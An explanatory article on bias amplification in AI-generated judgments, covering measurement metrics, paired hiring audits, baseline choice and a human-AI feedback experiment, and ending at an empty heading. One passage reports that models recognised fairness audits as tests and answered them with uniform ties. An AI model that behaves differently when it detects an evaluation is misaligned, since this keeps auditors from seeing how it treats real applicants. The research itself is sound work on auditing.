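# Bias amplification in AI-generated evaluations and value judgments

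## What does it mean for a model to amplify a bias?

Bias amplification is the tendency of a machine-learning model to show more bias than the data it learned from or the people it stands in for. The term comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort images or records into categories. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) uses the original, narrower sense, in which a model amplifies bias when it makes certain predictions about some groups more often than expected from the statistics of its training data.

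The same question now arises for generative models, which produce text or images on request. People use them to write reference letters, score job applicants, grade essays and get moral advice. The models learned to do this from human writing, which contains human prejudice. They could reproduce that prejudice unchanged, strengthen it, weaken it or introduce new prejudices. Many organizations rely on human oversight to catch biased outputs, which means that a person can check, change or reject what the model produces. But that person may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong.

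### From predicting text to passing judgment

A language model is first trained to predict text. In the procedure described in *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), the model works through a large collection of text, repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. After each round, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (its learned numerical weights) to reduce its prediction error. To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text.

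This procedure does not distinguish facts about the world from habits of the people who wrote about it. Suppose the letters in the collection tend to describe men in agentic language (words that present someone as leading and achieving) and women in communal language (words that present someone as warm and helpful). Then "leader" is more likely to follow a man's name than a woman's, and a model that predicts well will have learned this pattern.

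Developers then give the predictor further training, called post-training, to shape how it answers. *WildTrace* (2026) lists the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate well-crafted example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and shifts the model toward the preferred one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

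People choose the examples and preferences used in training, and their choices can affect the opinions a model expresses. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the opinions of two families of models during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) largely set those opinions, and later preference training rarely moved them. One base model became more neutral on immigration after fine-tuning on one public dataset and more supportive of it after fine-tuning on another. Training on human approval doesn't reliably remove prejudice either. Türkoğlu gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on rankings by about 40 mostly English-speaking workers. People preferred its answers to those of its much larger predecessor, GPT-3, but it did not score significantly better on two tests of gender and social bias.

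### Judgments without an answer key

A value judgment, or normative output, states what is good, right, deserved or preferable. Examples include verdicts, ratings, rankings and moral advice. Bhatia and colleagues use two questions to distinguish value judgments from facts. Answering "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" requires a value judgment, while answering "What is the current immigration rate?" requires a fact. Evaluative text is prose that assesses a person or a person's work, such as a reference letter, a performance review or feedback on an essay. Its wording can imply a judgment even when it contains no explicit verdict. For example, "she led the project" and "she helped with the project" can describe the same work, but a hiring committee will read them differently.

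Outputs like these are hard to check. Developers can test whether answers in mathematics and code are correct, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a form of training that rewards models for passing such tests. No equivalent test exists for a reference letter. The usual workaround is to have several people rate each item, merge their ratings into one "gold label", and count how often the model matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) objects that criteria are often ambiguous and that raters can disagree on principle, so one item may have several correct ratings.

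The objection has practical consequences. When Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate text for toxicity, the usual selection procedure picked a model that performed 34% worse than the one they chose by allowing for more than one reasonable rating. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that human and AI judges converged on items with a stable factual answer. But on advisory items, such as healthcare questions, the AI judges tended to overlook whether a patient could afford or reach the care, even when the answers they rated were medically accurate.

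Bias can't be found by counting errors in individual letters, because a letter that calls a man a leader or a woman dependable is not wrong. It appears only in the pattern across many letters, and some patterns are not the result of bias.

### Which differences count as bias

Social bias is a systematic difference in how groups of people are judged that is not explained by their relevant merits. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, contrasts bias with random error, which can distort a single result but balances out on average. A grader who is erratic with everyone is therefore unreliable but not biased.

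The condition about merit is harder to apply. If the men in a batch of applicants led more projects, letters that call more of them leaders are accurate. The same problem arises in US discrimination law, where disparate treatment, as Schwartz and colleagues summarize it, covers decisions that treat someone less favorably than *similarly situated* people because of a trait such as race or sex. Researchers can create similarly situated people with a paired audit, in which they give a model the same material twice and change only a signal of group membership, such as the name. Merit is then identical, so it cannot explain a consistent difference. Comparisons between real applicants are harder to interpret, partly because the record of someone's merits may already reflect earlier bias.

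A cognitive bias is a systematic error in reasoning, which need not involve social groups. Someone who prefers inaction in every dilemma, whatever the stakes, has a cognitive bias. If a model shows the same preference but gives the same advice whether the dilemma concerns a man or a woman, it shows no social bias. The literature often conflates the two. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that language models amplify human bias rather than merely mirror it, and cites racial stereotyping alongside textbook reasoning errors. The paper is a commentary, and one author holds equity in a company that works on debiasing. A finding that models exaggerate human reasoning errors is weak evidence about how they treat Black applicants, so each study should count only as evidence about the kind of bias it tested.

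### Four possible outcomes

In an invented example, people write reference letters for 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equally strong records. They describe 60% of the men and 50% of the women as leaders, a gap of 10 percentage points. A model then writes letters from the same records and describes 70% of the men and 50% of the women as leaders, which doubles the gap to 20 points.

This is amplification, meaning more bias in the same direction than in the baseline. The figure for women has not changed, so someone who read only the women's letters would notice nothing, but each woman now competes against men with stronger letters.

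If the model had called 60% of men and 50% of women leaders, it would have reproduced the bias, and at 56% and 52% it would have reduced it. If the model's letters had shown a gap and the human letters had not, the model would have created a new bias. It would also have created one if it had called 50% of men and 60% of women leaders, because the human letters contain no bias in that direction to amplify.

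Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite two cases of models creating a bias, though only the second is a social bias as it stands. In the first, models prefer text written by other models to text written by people, which training data is unlikely to explain. In the second, models performing selection tasks developed preferences among invented groups, even though the experimenters had controlled for the quality of the candidates. Because the groups were invented, there was no human prejudice about them to copy.

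A model that reproduces a bias without amplifying it can still be unfair. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS showed almost no amplification, yet at every realistic cutoff for "high risk", the rate at which it wrongly flagged people differed widely between two racial groups. Training labels for such tools usually come from arrest records, which are themselves biased, and a tool that matches those labels reproduces their biases.

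### Compared with what?

Calling a model "more biased" requires a comparison. Three comparison points are common: the model's training data, people doing the same task, and statistics about the world. The example uses the second, comparing the model with human letter writers. If we invent figures for the other two, the same 20-point gap in the model's letters is described differently under each comparison.

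| Comparison point | Men | Women | Gap | The model's 20-point gap counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in the training data: called leaders | 75% | 50% | 25 points | Reduction |
| People writing about the same candidates: called leaders | 60% | 50% | 10 points | Amplification |
| The profession as a whole: hold management posts | 45% | 25% | 20 points | Reproduction |

All three descriptions are correct because they answer different questions. Comparing the model with its training data shows whether training added bias. Comparing it with the human writers shows whether applicants would be worse off if an employer replaced those writers with the model, which is usually what an employer or regulator needs to know. Comparing it with world statistics shows whether its output resembles current society. That resemblance is a poor defense here because the candidates have equal records and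 the profession's 20-point gap may result from past discrimination.

Whether a model appears to amplify a bias depends on the baseline used for comparison. Wang and Russakovsky measured how strongly FitBERT, a model that fills in blanks in sentences, tied occupations to "he" or "she". On their scale, zero means no amplification. They measured 0.037 ± 0.031 against English Wikipedia, part of the model's training data, but found no amplification when they compared the same outputs with 2016 US labor statistics. Against an even split between the two pronouns, they got 0.137, but distance from that ideal measures total bias without showing whether the model added any. FitBERT favored "he" across occupations, which enlarged the bias for some and shrank it for others, and these effects roughly cancelled in the labor-statistics average.

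A measure of amplification also has to compare similar cases. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) shows how much this can matter, using the image generator Stable Diffusion. For engineers, the model's apparent amplification disappears when its outputs are compared only with training images whose captions don't mention gender. Women appear in 25% of all training images whose captions mention an engineer, but in 10% of the images the model generated. Captions often mention gender when it is unexpected ("female mechanic"), whereas the test prompts never mentioned it. Among training images with engineer captions that contain no gender words, about 10% show women.

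Across 62 occupations, the average amplification was initially 12.57 percentage points. It fell to 4.35 when Seshadri and colleagues used only captions that resembled the prompts and contained no gender words, and to 0.68 when they used the captions themselves as prompts. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from the mismatch between captions and prompts. This result comes from one image model and would need testing before being applied to letters. The explanation also doesn't change the output for a user who asks for an engineer and gets a woman one time in ten.

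For most commercial language models, nobody outside the company can compare the outputs with the training data. Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that effects in model outputs are typically "exaggerated relative to the training data and the humans who produced it", but they also note that nearly all the research they cite came from outsiders without access to training data. Their comparison with humans is therefore much easier to test than their comparison with the data.

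Whether a model appears more biased than people can depend on which people it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had one AI judge score 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each one's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others'. The two panels also followed different procedures (the experts saw one another's scores before a second round), so the cause of the split is unclear. The study did not test for social bias, but a finding that a model is "more biased than humans" has the same weakness, because a different set of humans might have produced a different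 gap.

### A small gap over a million judgments

Many measured gaps are far smaller than 20 points. With a 2-point gap, for example, letters might call 52% of men leaders and 50% of equally qualified women. For a manager who writes 50 letters, half of them about women, that gap amounts to half a letter fewer calling a woman a leader, which no one could detect, including the manager. A model that writes a million letters, half of them about women, would call 10,000 fewer women leaders than it would at the men's rate. Over that many letters, the model's random variation largely cancels out, while the gap remains.

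The harm from amplification is the harm a model adds beyond what people would have done. Suppose a model writes a million recommendation letters, half of them for women, and the share that include a certain word of praise is 2 percentage points lower for women than for men. That gap means 10,000 women miss out on the word. If people would have written the letters with the same 2-point gap, just as many women would have missed out, and none of the harm comes from amplification. If people's gap would have been 1 point, switching to the model accounts for 5,000 of the 10,000.

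Whether a rule of thumb catches a 2-point gap depends on how common the favorable judgment is. In hiring, for example, US federal guidelines generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact when it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hired 52% of men and 50% of women, the ratio would be 0.96, well above that threshold. If it hired 4% of men and 2% of women, the gap would still be 2 points and 10,000 women per million decisions would still miss out on a job, but the ratio would be 0.5, well below the threshold.

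## How is amplification measured in choices and scores?

Researchers can measure bias in choices and scores by counting how often each group gets a particular outcome, such as being shortlisted for a job or getting the top mark on an essay. They need other measures for prose and for opinions spread across several possible answers. Most of the counting methods come from research on image classifiers, and some early mistakes in that research are easy to repeat in hiring or grading.

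### The first metric

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the first metric for bias amplification. One of their two collections of photographs, imSitu, has labels for the activity in each photograph and for the person doing it. They defined the bias of an activity toward a group as that group's share of the people doing it:

$$b(o,g)=\frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

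Here $o$ is the activity, $g$ is the group, $c(o,g)$ is the number of photographs that contain both, and the sum runs over all the groups. In the training photographs, about 66% of the people cooking were women. The trained model labeled the cook as a woman in 84% of the new photographs it labeled as cooking. The bias score therefore rose by 0.18.

For each activity in which one gender had more than half the roles, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the training score from the score in the model's predictions. They then averaged the differences to get an overall figure, which was 0.050 for activities in imSitu and 0.036 for objects in the second collection, MS-COCO. They did not need correct labels for the new photographs because they assumed that these photographs resemble the training photographs.

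Wang and Russakovsky found three faults in the metric, one of which arises when groups differ in size. Suppose a dataset has 90 men and 30 women, and people label 30 of the men and 20 of the women as leaders. A woman is twice as likely as a man to have the label, but men make up 60% of the leaders, so the metric records a bias toward men. If a model then labels every woman and no men as leaders, it strengthens the link between women and leadership as far as possible, but the metric gives −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias. The same error occurred for ovens in MS-COCO, which has about 2.5 times as many men as women.

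The metric also counts only groups with more than an even share of a label. In an example with three groups, a model gave the label to no one in the most disfavored group, but the score was still zero because the leading group's share hadn't changed.

The metric also merges two kinds of error, mislabeling objects and mislabeling people's gender. In MS-COCO, men's share of the people pictured with keyboards rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. The share rose because the model too often labeled a person near a keyboard as a man, even though it detected keyboards too rarely in photographs of men. The model was overusing the label "man" in general. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted its cutoff so that the total number of men was correct, the average amplification for MS-COCO fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

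### A metric with a direction

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement, directional bias amplification, is

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\rightarrow}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a,t}\big[\,y_{at}\Delta_{at}+(1-y_{at})(-\Delta_{at})\,\big]$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of groups and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of outcomes, such as "leader". The vertical bars stand for the number of items in each set, so the formula is an average over every pairing of a group $a$ with an outcome $t$. The quantity being averaged starts from a change in rate:

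$$\Delta_{at}=P(\hat{T}_t=1\mid A_a=1)-P(T_t=1\mid A_a=1)$$

$A_a=1$ means that a person belongs to group $a$, $T_t=1$ that the person has outcome $t$ in the data, and $\hat{T}_t=1$ that the model predicted that outcome. $\Delta_{at}$ is the rate at which the model predicts the outcome for the group minus the group's rate in the data.

The term $y_{at}$ equals 1 if the group and the outcome occur together in the data more often than they would if they were unrelated, that is, if the share of people with both is larger than the group's share multiplied by the outcome's share. Otherwise it equals 0, and the formula reverses the sign of the change, so that a further drop for a disfavored group counts as amplification.

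Suppose people marked 60% of men and 40% of women as leaders in a dataset with equal numbers of each, and a model trained on it marks 75% of the men and 30% of the women. Men marked as leaders make up 0.30 of everyone in the data, which is above the 0.25 expected if sex and leadership were unrelated, so the switch is 1 for men. Women marked as leaders make up 0.20, which is below 0.25, so the switch is 0 for women.

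| Group | Leaders in the data | Leaders according to the model | Change | Change in the direction of the existing bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 75% | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Women | 40% | 30% | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The score is the average of the last column, 0.125.

Because the switch accounts for the size of each group, the unequal numbers of men and women (90 and 30) no longer distort the example's score, which is now +0.33. The formula above covers only how a person's group influences the predicted outcome. A second version measures how the outcome influences the model's prediction of the group, and it covers the keyboard error. Hiring and grading models don't need to predict anyone's sex, so the first version is the relevant one here.

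Scores from different papers may not be on the same scale. In the example, the gap between men and women grew by 25 points, from 20 to 45. The directional score is half that increase, or 0.125, because it averages over two groups. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the whole increase, which here would be 0.25.

Their study applies the idea to grading. They trained BERT, a small language model, on human-scored answers to five questions from California's eighth-grade science test, then compared how often English learners and other students got the top mark. On all five questions, the gap between the two groups was wider in the model's scores than in the human scores, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the original gap. They used only 1% of the available training answers to imitate a test with few examples, so the result may not hold for a grader trained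 on plenty of data.

### What a low score can hide

A directional score of zero means that the model is as biased as its data, and *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* describes a negative score as dampening. But a model can get a negative score by reversing the bias. With the same data, in which 60% of men and 40% of women are marked as leaders, a model that marks 50% of each group scores −0.10. A model that marks 40% of men and 60% of women scores −0.20, which looks better, but its bias is as large as the data's and now disadvantages men.

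*DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) sets out to fix a different problem, which arises when the data are balanced. Suppose half of each group are leaders in the data, and the model marks 60% of men and 40% of women as leaders. The data contain no association between gender and leadership, so the switch is 0 for both groups and the two changes cancel. The model has created a bias but scores zero, the same as a model that created none. This can happen in practice because balanced labels don't guarantee unbiased data. If the women in a set of cooking photographs tend to wear hairnets and the men don't, a model can learn to link hairnets, women and cooking even when half the cooks are men.

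Tokas and colleagues instead measure how accurately a simple program can guess the outcome from the group, first using the labels in the data and then using the model's predictions. Their score is the difference between the two accuracies divided by their sum. In the balanced example, the program is right 50% of the time and then 60%, so the score is 0.10/1.10, or about 0.09. The score detects the new bias in this example, but a full reversal from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60% scores zero because accuracy doesn't depend on which group is ahead. The safest practice is to publish each group's rates next to any summary score.

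### The paired audit

All of these metrics require the data that the model learned from, or something to stand in for it. A paired audit requires only access to the model. The design comes from labor economics. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of test on 14 language models:

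1. They collected about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each advertisement they wrote four candidate profiles, with an education and a work history.
3. They made two copies of each profile and gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name.
4. They told the model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one copy at a time, and had it answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
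5. They compared the two answers within each of the 24,024 pairs.

Only pairs with two different answers provide evidence of bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It said yes only to the White name in 953 of them and only to the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs, so the gap in yes rates is 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such a split. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should divide about evenly. The test statistic is $(|953-443|-1)^2/(953+443)$, or about 186. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time.

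The design depends on names, which are an imperfect signal because they can suggest social class as well as race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites evidence that names trigger cultural assumptions in language models even outside selection tasks.

Another difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being audited. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five recent models rank candidates for jobs, loans and emergency care. When four applications were identical except for names signaling race, the models always ranked them as tied, but they also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. These ties are therefore little evidence of how fairly a model would rank applicants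 with different records.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore built a disguised version, in which the applications varied in quality and each race appeared equally often at every quality level and list position. Across all their tests, which also included ratings and yes-or-no decisions, they found no reliable racial difference. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as the largest demographic effect they measured, or perhaps larger. An audit that always listed the White candidate first could thus report racial bias when it had found only a preference for the first candidate listed.

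They also checked what their audit could detect by planting disparities of known size in the emergency-care rankings. When they planted a disparity of 0.50 rank positions, they measured 0.48. When they planted 0.10, they measured 0.08, but the margin of error included zero. An audit that finds no disparity therefore rules out only disparities large enough for it to detect.

### The selection-rate ratio

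Real applicants don't come in matched pairs, so employers usually check their decisions with the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's rate of being chosen divided by another's. In the leadership example, the ratio is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, in the data and 0.30/0.75, or 0.40, in the model's output. Both are below the usual warning threshold of 0.8, so a pass-or-fail check would treat them alike. Only a comparison of the two ratios shows that the model widened the gap.

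The ratio also depends on which outcome an auditor counts. If an employer hires 4% of men and 2% of women, the ratio for hiring is 0.5. The same employer rejects 96% of men and 98% of women, so the ratio for rejection is 0.98.

A low ratio can reflect real differences in qualifications, and decisions can be unfair even when the ratio is close to 1. If 100 women and 100 men were hired but would have been rejected under a different name, the ratio could still be 1, although 200 decisions depended on a name. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that the ratio could not identify individual biased decisions, but that changing the group signal and checking whether the decision changed could. The test covered two datasets, only one of them about hiring, and used scoring models that the researchers had trained themselves.

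The 0.8 threshold comes from federal guidelines that are losing their official standing. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law against job discrimination, approved a final rule in December 2026 rescinding the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the commission had said the planned change would not affect how other agencies apply them.

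### Adding a comparison point

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points is evidence of bias, because the paired candidates had the same qualifications. Testing for amplification also requires a comparison with human decisions. Gao and colleagues used a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points in favor of White names. The model was slightly more biased than those employers, but less biased than the employers in the older experiment in Boston and Chicago, where the gap was about 3.2 points.

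The half-point difference is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the human estimate has its own margin of error and the employers were filling real vacancies, while the model gave one-word answers about short profiles. Several newer models in the audit favored Black names, the opposite of the employers' bias, so they can't have amplified it.

Gao and colleagues followed the design of the field experiment but put a model in the employer's place. The training data for most commercial models is closed, so outsiders need a substitute for it, such as human judgments. These work well if the people and the model assess the same cases under the same instructions. The comparison can then show whether replacing those people with the model would widen the gap, but not whether training added bias, because the model may have accurately reproduced text that was more biased than the people in the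 study.

Labor statistics are easier to get but prove less. Researchers can use them to compare a model's output with the current workforce, but not to tell whether the model treats equally qualified people equally. The statistics also don't show what was in the training data, where nurses or engineers may appear in quite different proportions than in the workforce.

Some researchers measure the distance from an even split instead of from a real-world baseline, but they still have to choose which options to include. Wang and Russakovsky gave the fill-in-the-blank model FitBERT a score of 0.137 when they assumed an even split between "he" and "she". Adding "they" as a third option lowered the score to 0.091, though the model's outputs did not change.

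### When the baseline doesn't match the test

Access to the training data doesn't settle the matter either. With the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose training data is public, most of the amplification that Seshadri and colleagues first measured came from a mismatch between training captions and test prompts. They called that first result a paradox: training teaches a model to match its data, so why would it exaggerate them? Their measure for each occupation was

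$$|G-50|-|T-50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images. It shows how much farther the output is from an even split. For engineers, $G$ was 10 and $T$ was 25, which gives 15 points of amplification.

But the 25% was an average across two sets of images. Women appeared in 40% of the engineer images whose captions mentioned gender and in about 10% of the rest. Only the captions in the second set resembled the prompts, and measured against that set, the amplification is zero. Captions for mechanics also mentioned gender more often when the image showed a woman (68%) than when it showed a man (30%).

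The captions and prompts differed in more than gender words. A caption containing "president" might refer to the head of a local business association, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produced national leaders. Leaving out captions with gender words reduced the average amplification from 12.57 points to 8.66. Choosing captions worded like the prompts reduced it to 6.76, and doing both reduced it to 4.35.

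Some amplification may be real. The near-zero result with training captions as prompts is only limited evidence against this, because many of those captions state the person's gender and so largely determine the gender shown in the image. Among captions that don't state it, amplification was 2.05 points. Amplification also varied with the wording of the prompt. With the best-matched captions, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone in an occupation and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" someone in the same occupation.

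The same error is possible with text. Someone who compared a model's reference letters for recent graduates with a collection of letters for senior professors would be measuring the difference between graduates and professors along with any bias.

### Typos that look like bias

Large studies often use a second language model to judge whether each text is biased. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that spelling mistakes can mislead these judges. They began with 3,822 short answers to questions that invite a stereotype. In one example, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. Four judge models classified each answer as siding with one person, the other, or neither. They then added typos at a rate meant to resemble ordinary messages and had the judges classify the answers again.

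| Judge | Changed from neutral to taking a side | Changed from taking a side to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

If typos only made the judges less accurate, the two columns should be similar. They are for GPT-5.4, where the difference could be due to chance. For the weaker judges, typos mostly produced signs of bias in answers that the same judge had called neutral. These false signs were most common for religion and disability when Ryu and colleagues combined typos with slang and missing punctuation. The researchers didn't check whether the judges picked the person the stereotype would target. The counts therefore show judges taking sides without good reason, which a bias test would still record as bias.

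People make more typos than models, so a judge that wrongly flags typos as bias would find false bias mainly in the human text. The human baseline would then look more biased than it is, which could hide real amplification by the model. Researchers can guard against this by correcting the spelling in both sets of texts before judging them.

### Repeating the measurement

Bias scores can vary substantially between training runs of the same kind of model. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of image classifier five times each. The ranking by accuracy was consistent, but the amplification scores varied too much between runs to show which kind was fairer. The researchers recommend reporting a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 gave no margin of error for a fairness result. In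 the study of science tests, Wang and colleagues trained their grader ten times. On one question, the average amplification was 0.0073 with a standard deviation of 0.0066, so a single run could easily have shown no amplification.

Researchers who can't retrain a commercial model can still test how much a result depends on the cases used. Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each job advertisement, and answers about the same job tend to be alike, so treating all 24,024 pairs as independent would overstate the evidence. They therefore drew a new set of advertisements at random from the original, allowing repeats and keeping the set the same size, and recalculated the gap. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results for GPT-3.5-turbo ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. This interval accounts for the choice of jobs but not for the wording of the instructions, which stayed the same throughout.

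Testing many groups or models at once creates false alarms. With 36 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about two should look significant even if there is no bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran applied a stricter significance standard across all 36 of theirs. After a similar correction, two of the smaller gaps that Gao and colleagues found were no longer significant. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a hiring audit that uses both confidence intervals and this kind of correction, but still calls for repeated trials before anyone relies on the results, for example in court.

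A claim of amplification should rest on the interval around the difference between the model's gap and the human baseline gap. The interval around the model's gap alone can exclude zero, which is evidence of bias, even when that difference is too uncertain to establish amplification.

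## Why would training make a model more biased than its data?

A model that matches its data should be no more biased than the data. Some of the amplification happens outside training, when a program turns the model's probabilities into a single answer. Noisy labels can increase it, and so can post-training methods that push a model toward whatever most raters prefer.

### Guessing the majority

Suppose that 53% of the faces in a training set have the label "sad" and the rest have the label "happy", and that nothing in the pictures helps to predict the label. A model that always answers "sad" is right 53% of the time. A model that answers "sad" at random for 53% of the faces is right slightly less often, because it gets 53% of the sad faces right but only 47% of the happy ones:

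$$0.53^2+0.47^2\approx 0.502$$

Anyone who picks models for accuracy will prefer the one that always answers "sad". That model turns a 53% majority into 100%, while one that answers randomly in the same proportions as the data keeps it at 53%.

Both models may have learned that "sad" has a probability of 0.53, which matches the data exactly. A program then amplifies the bias by keeping only the most probable label.

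This step can also turn a modest difference between groups into a total one. Suppose people called 60% of the men and 40% of the women in a dataset leaders, and a model is given each person's sex but no useful information about their work. Its most accurate rule is to call every man a leader and no woman a leader, so the gap grows from 20 points to 100. Good information about people's work would weaken the effect, because relying on sex would then improve accuracy less.

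Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so they don't always give the likeliest answer. But users and developers can adjust a setting called temperature, which changes the probabilities before the pick. At temperature $T$, a probability $p_i$ becomes

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the program squares them and rescales them to add up to 1, so a 60/40 choice becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. The table applies the formula to two invented cases, each with a 10-point gap between how often a model calls men leaders and how often it calls women leaders.

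| Temperature | Men 60%, women 50% | Gap | Men 90%, women 80% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% and 50% | 10 points | 90% and 80% | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 69.2% and 50% | 19.2 points | 98.8% and 94.1% | 4.7 points |
| 0.2 | 88.4% and 50% | 38.4 points | over 99.9% and 99.9% | 0.1 points |

A low temperature always strengthens the majority answer, but it only sometimes widens the gap between groups. When "leader" is already the more likely word for both men and women, the gap nearly disappears. The formula also covers only a single choice between two words. A letter involves hundreds of choices, each affecting the ones that follow, so the table doesn't show how biased a whole letter would be.

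### From 53% to 65%

Real pictures usually carry some information, so a model does better than a fixed guess. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested how much amplification remains in that case. They showed 50 people 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were computer-made blends of sad and happy expressions, so the researchers knew the correct answer for every set. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time.

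Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65.33% of them as "more sad". When they trained the network on the correct answers instead, it was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias, so the network's design alone can't explain the result.

They suspected that noise in the labels was the cause. The participants had been right only 63% of the time, and a network that can't predict such erratic answers from the faces can still gain accuracy by leaning toward the more common answer. To test this, they trained the network on two more sets of labels with the same 3-point bias, one otherwise correct and the other otherwise random.

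| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias toward "more sad" in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with a small bias added | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| The participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a small bias added | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The network reproduced the bias when trained on nearly correct labels, but classified every case as "more sad" when trained on random labels, as the majority-guess calculation predicts. Training on the participants' labels gave a result between these two.

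If language models behave the same way, they are likely to amplify bias in value judgments, because people who rate letters or essays often disagree. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it used a small image network and studied a general tendency to see sadness, a perceptual bias that doesn't disadvantage any social group.

### People who work with the biased network

In a further stage of the experiment, 50 new participants worked with the trained network. They first judged 150 sets of faces alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same faces, and could then change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they switched about a third of the time.

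Glickman and Sharot were more interested in the answers people gave before they saw the network's. The share of these answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.72% in the first of six blocks to 61.44% in the last, with an average of 56.3%. The participants could not have been copying answers they had not yet seen, so they must have picked up the network's tendency to answer "more sad".

A parallel experiment replaced the network with people and found no significant increase in bias. Fifty participants studied the original group's answers and then judged new faces. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more than the original 53%. Another 50 people then worked with the answers of those fifty participants, and their own judgments did not change significantly (from 50.6% to 51.45%).

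This control is imperfect because the people in the middle stage probably started with the same slight bias, and they drew on a lifetime of reading faces as well as on the answers they studied. The last group also had a much weaker bias to pick up than the people who worked with the network.

Two more versions of the experiment separated the effect of the network's answers from the effect of believing they came from an AI. In one, the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from a person, and the share of "more sad" answers reached 55.28% in the last block. In the other, they presented human answers as an AI's, and the share reached 54.6%. Both figures are well below the 61.44% in the main experiment, so the strong drift there seems to have required both a more biased source and the belief that it was an AI.

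Accurate advice, by contrast, improved people's judgments. In a separate task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.03 to 13.48 points, while working with one that overestimated by about 25 points raised their bias from 0.62 to 2.66 points. Relative to the participants' starting points, the two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants believed that the accurate one had influenced them more.

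### When amplification does not appear

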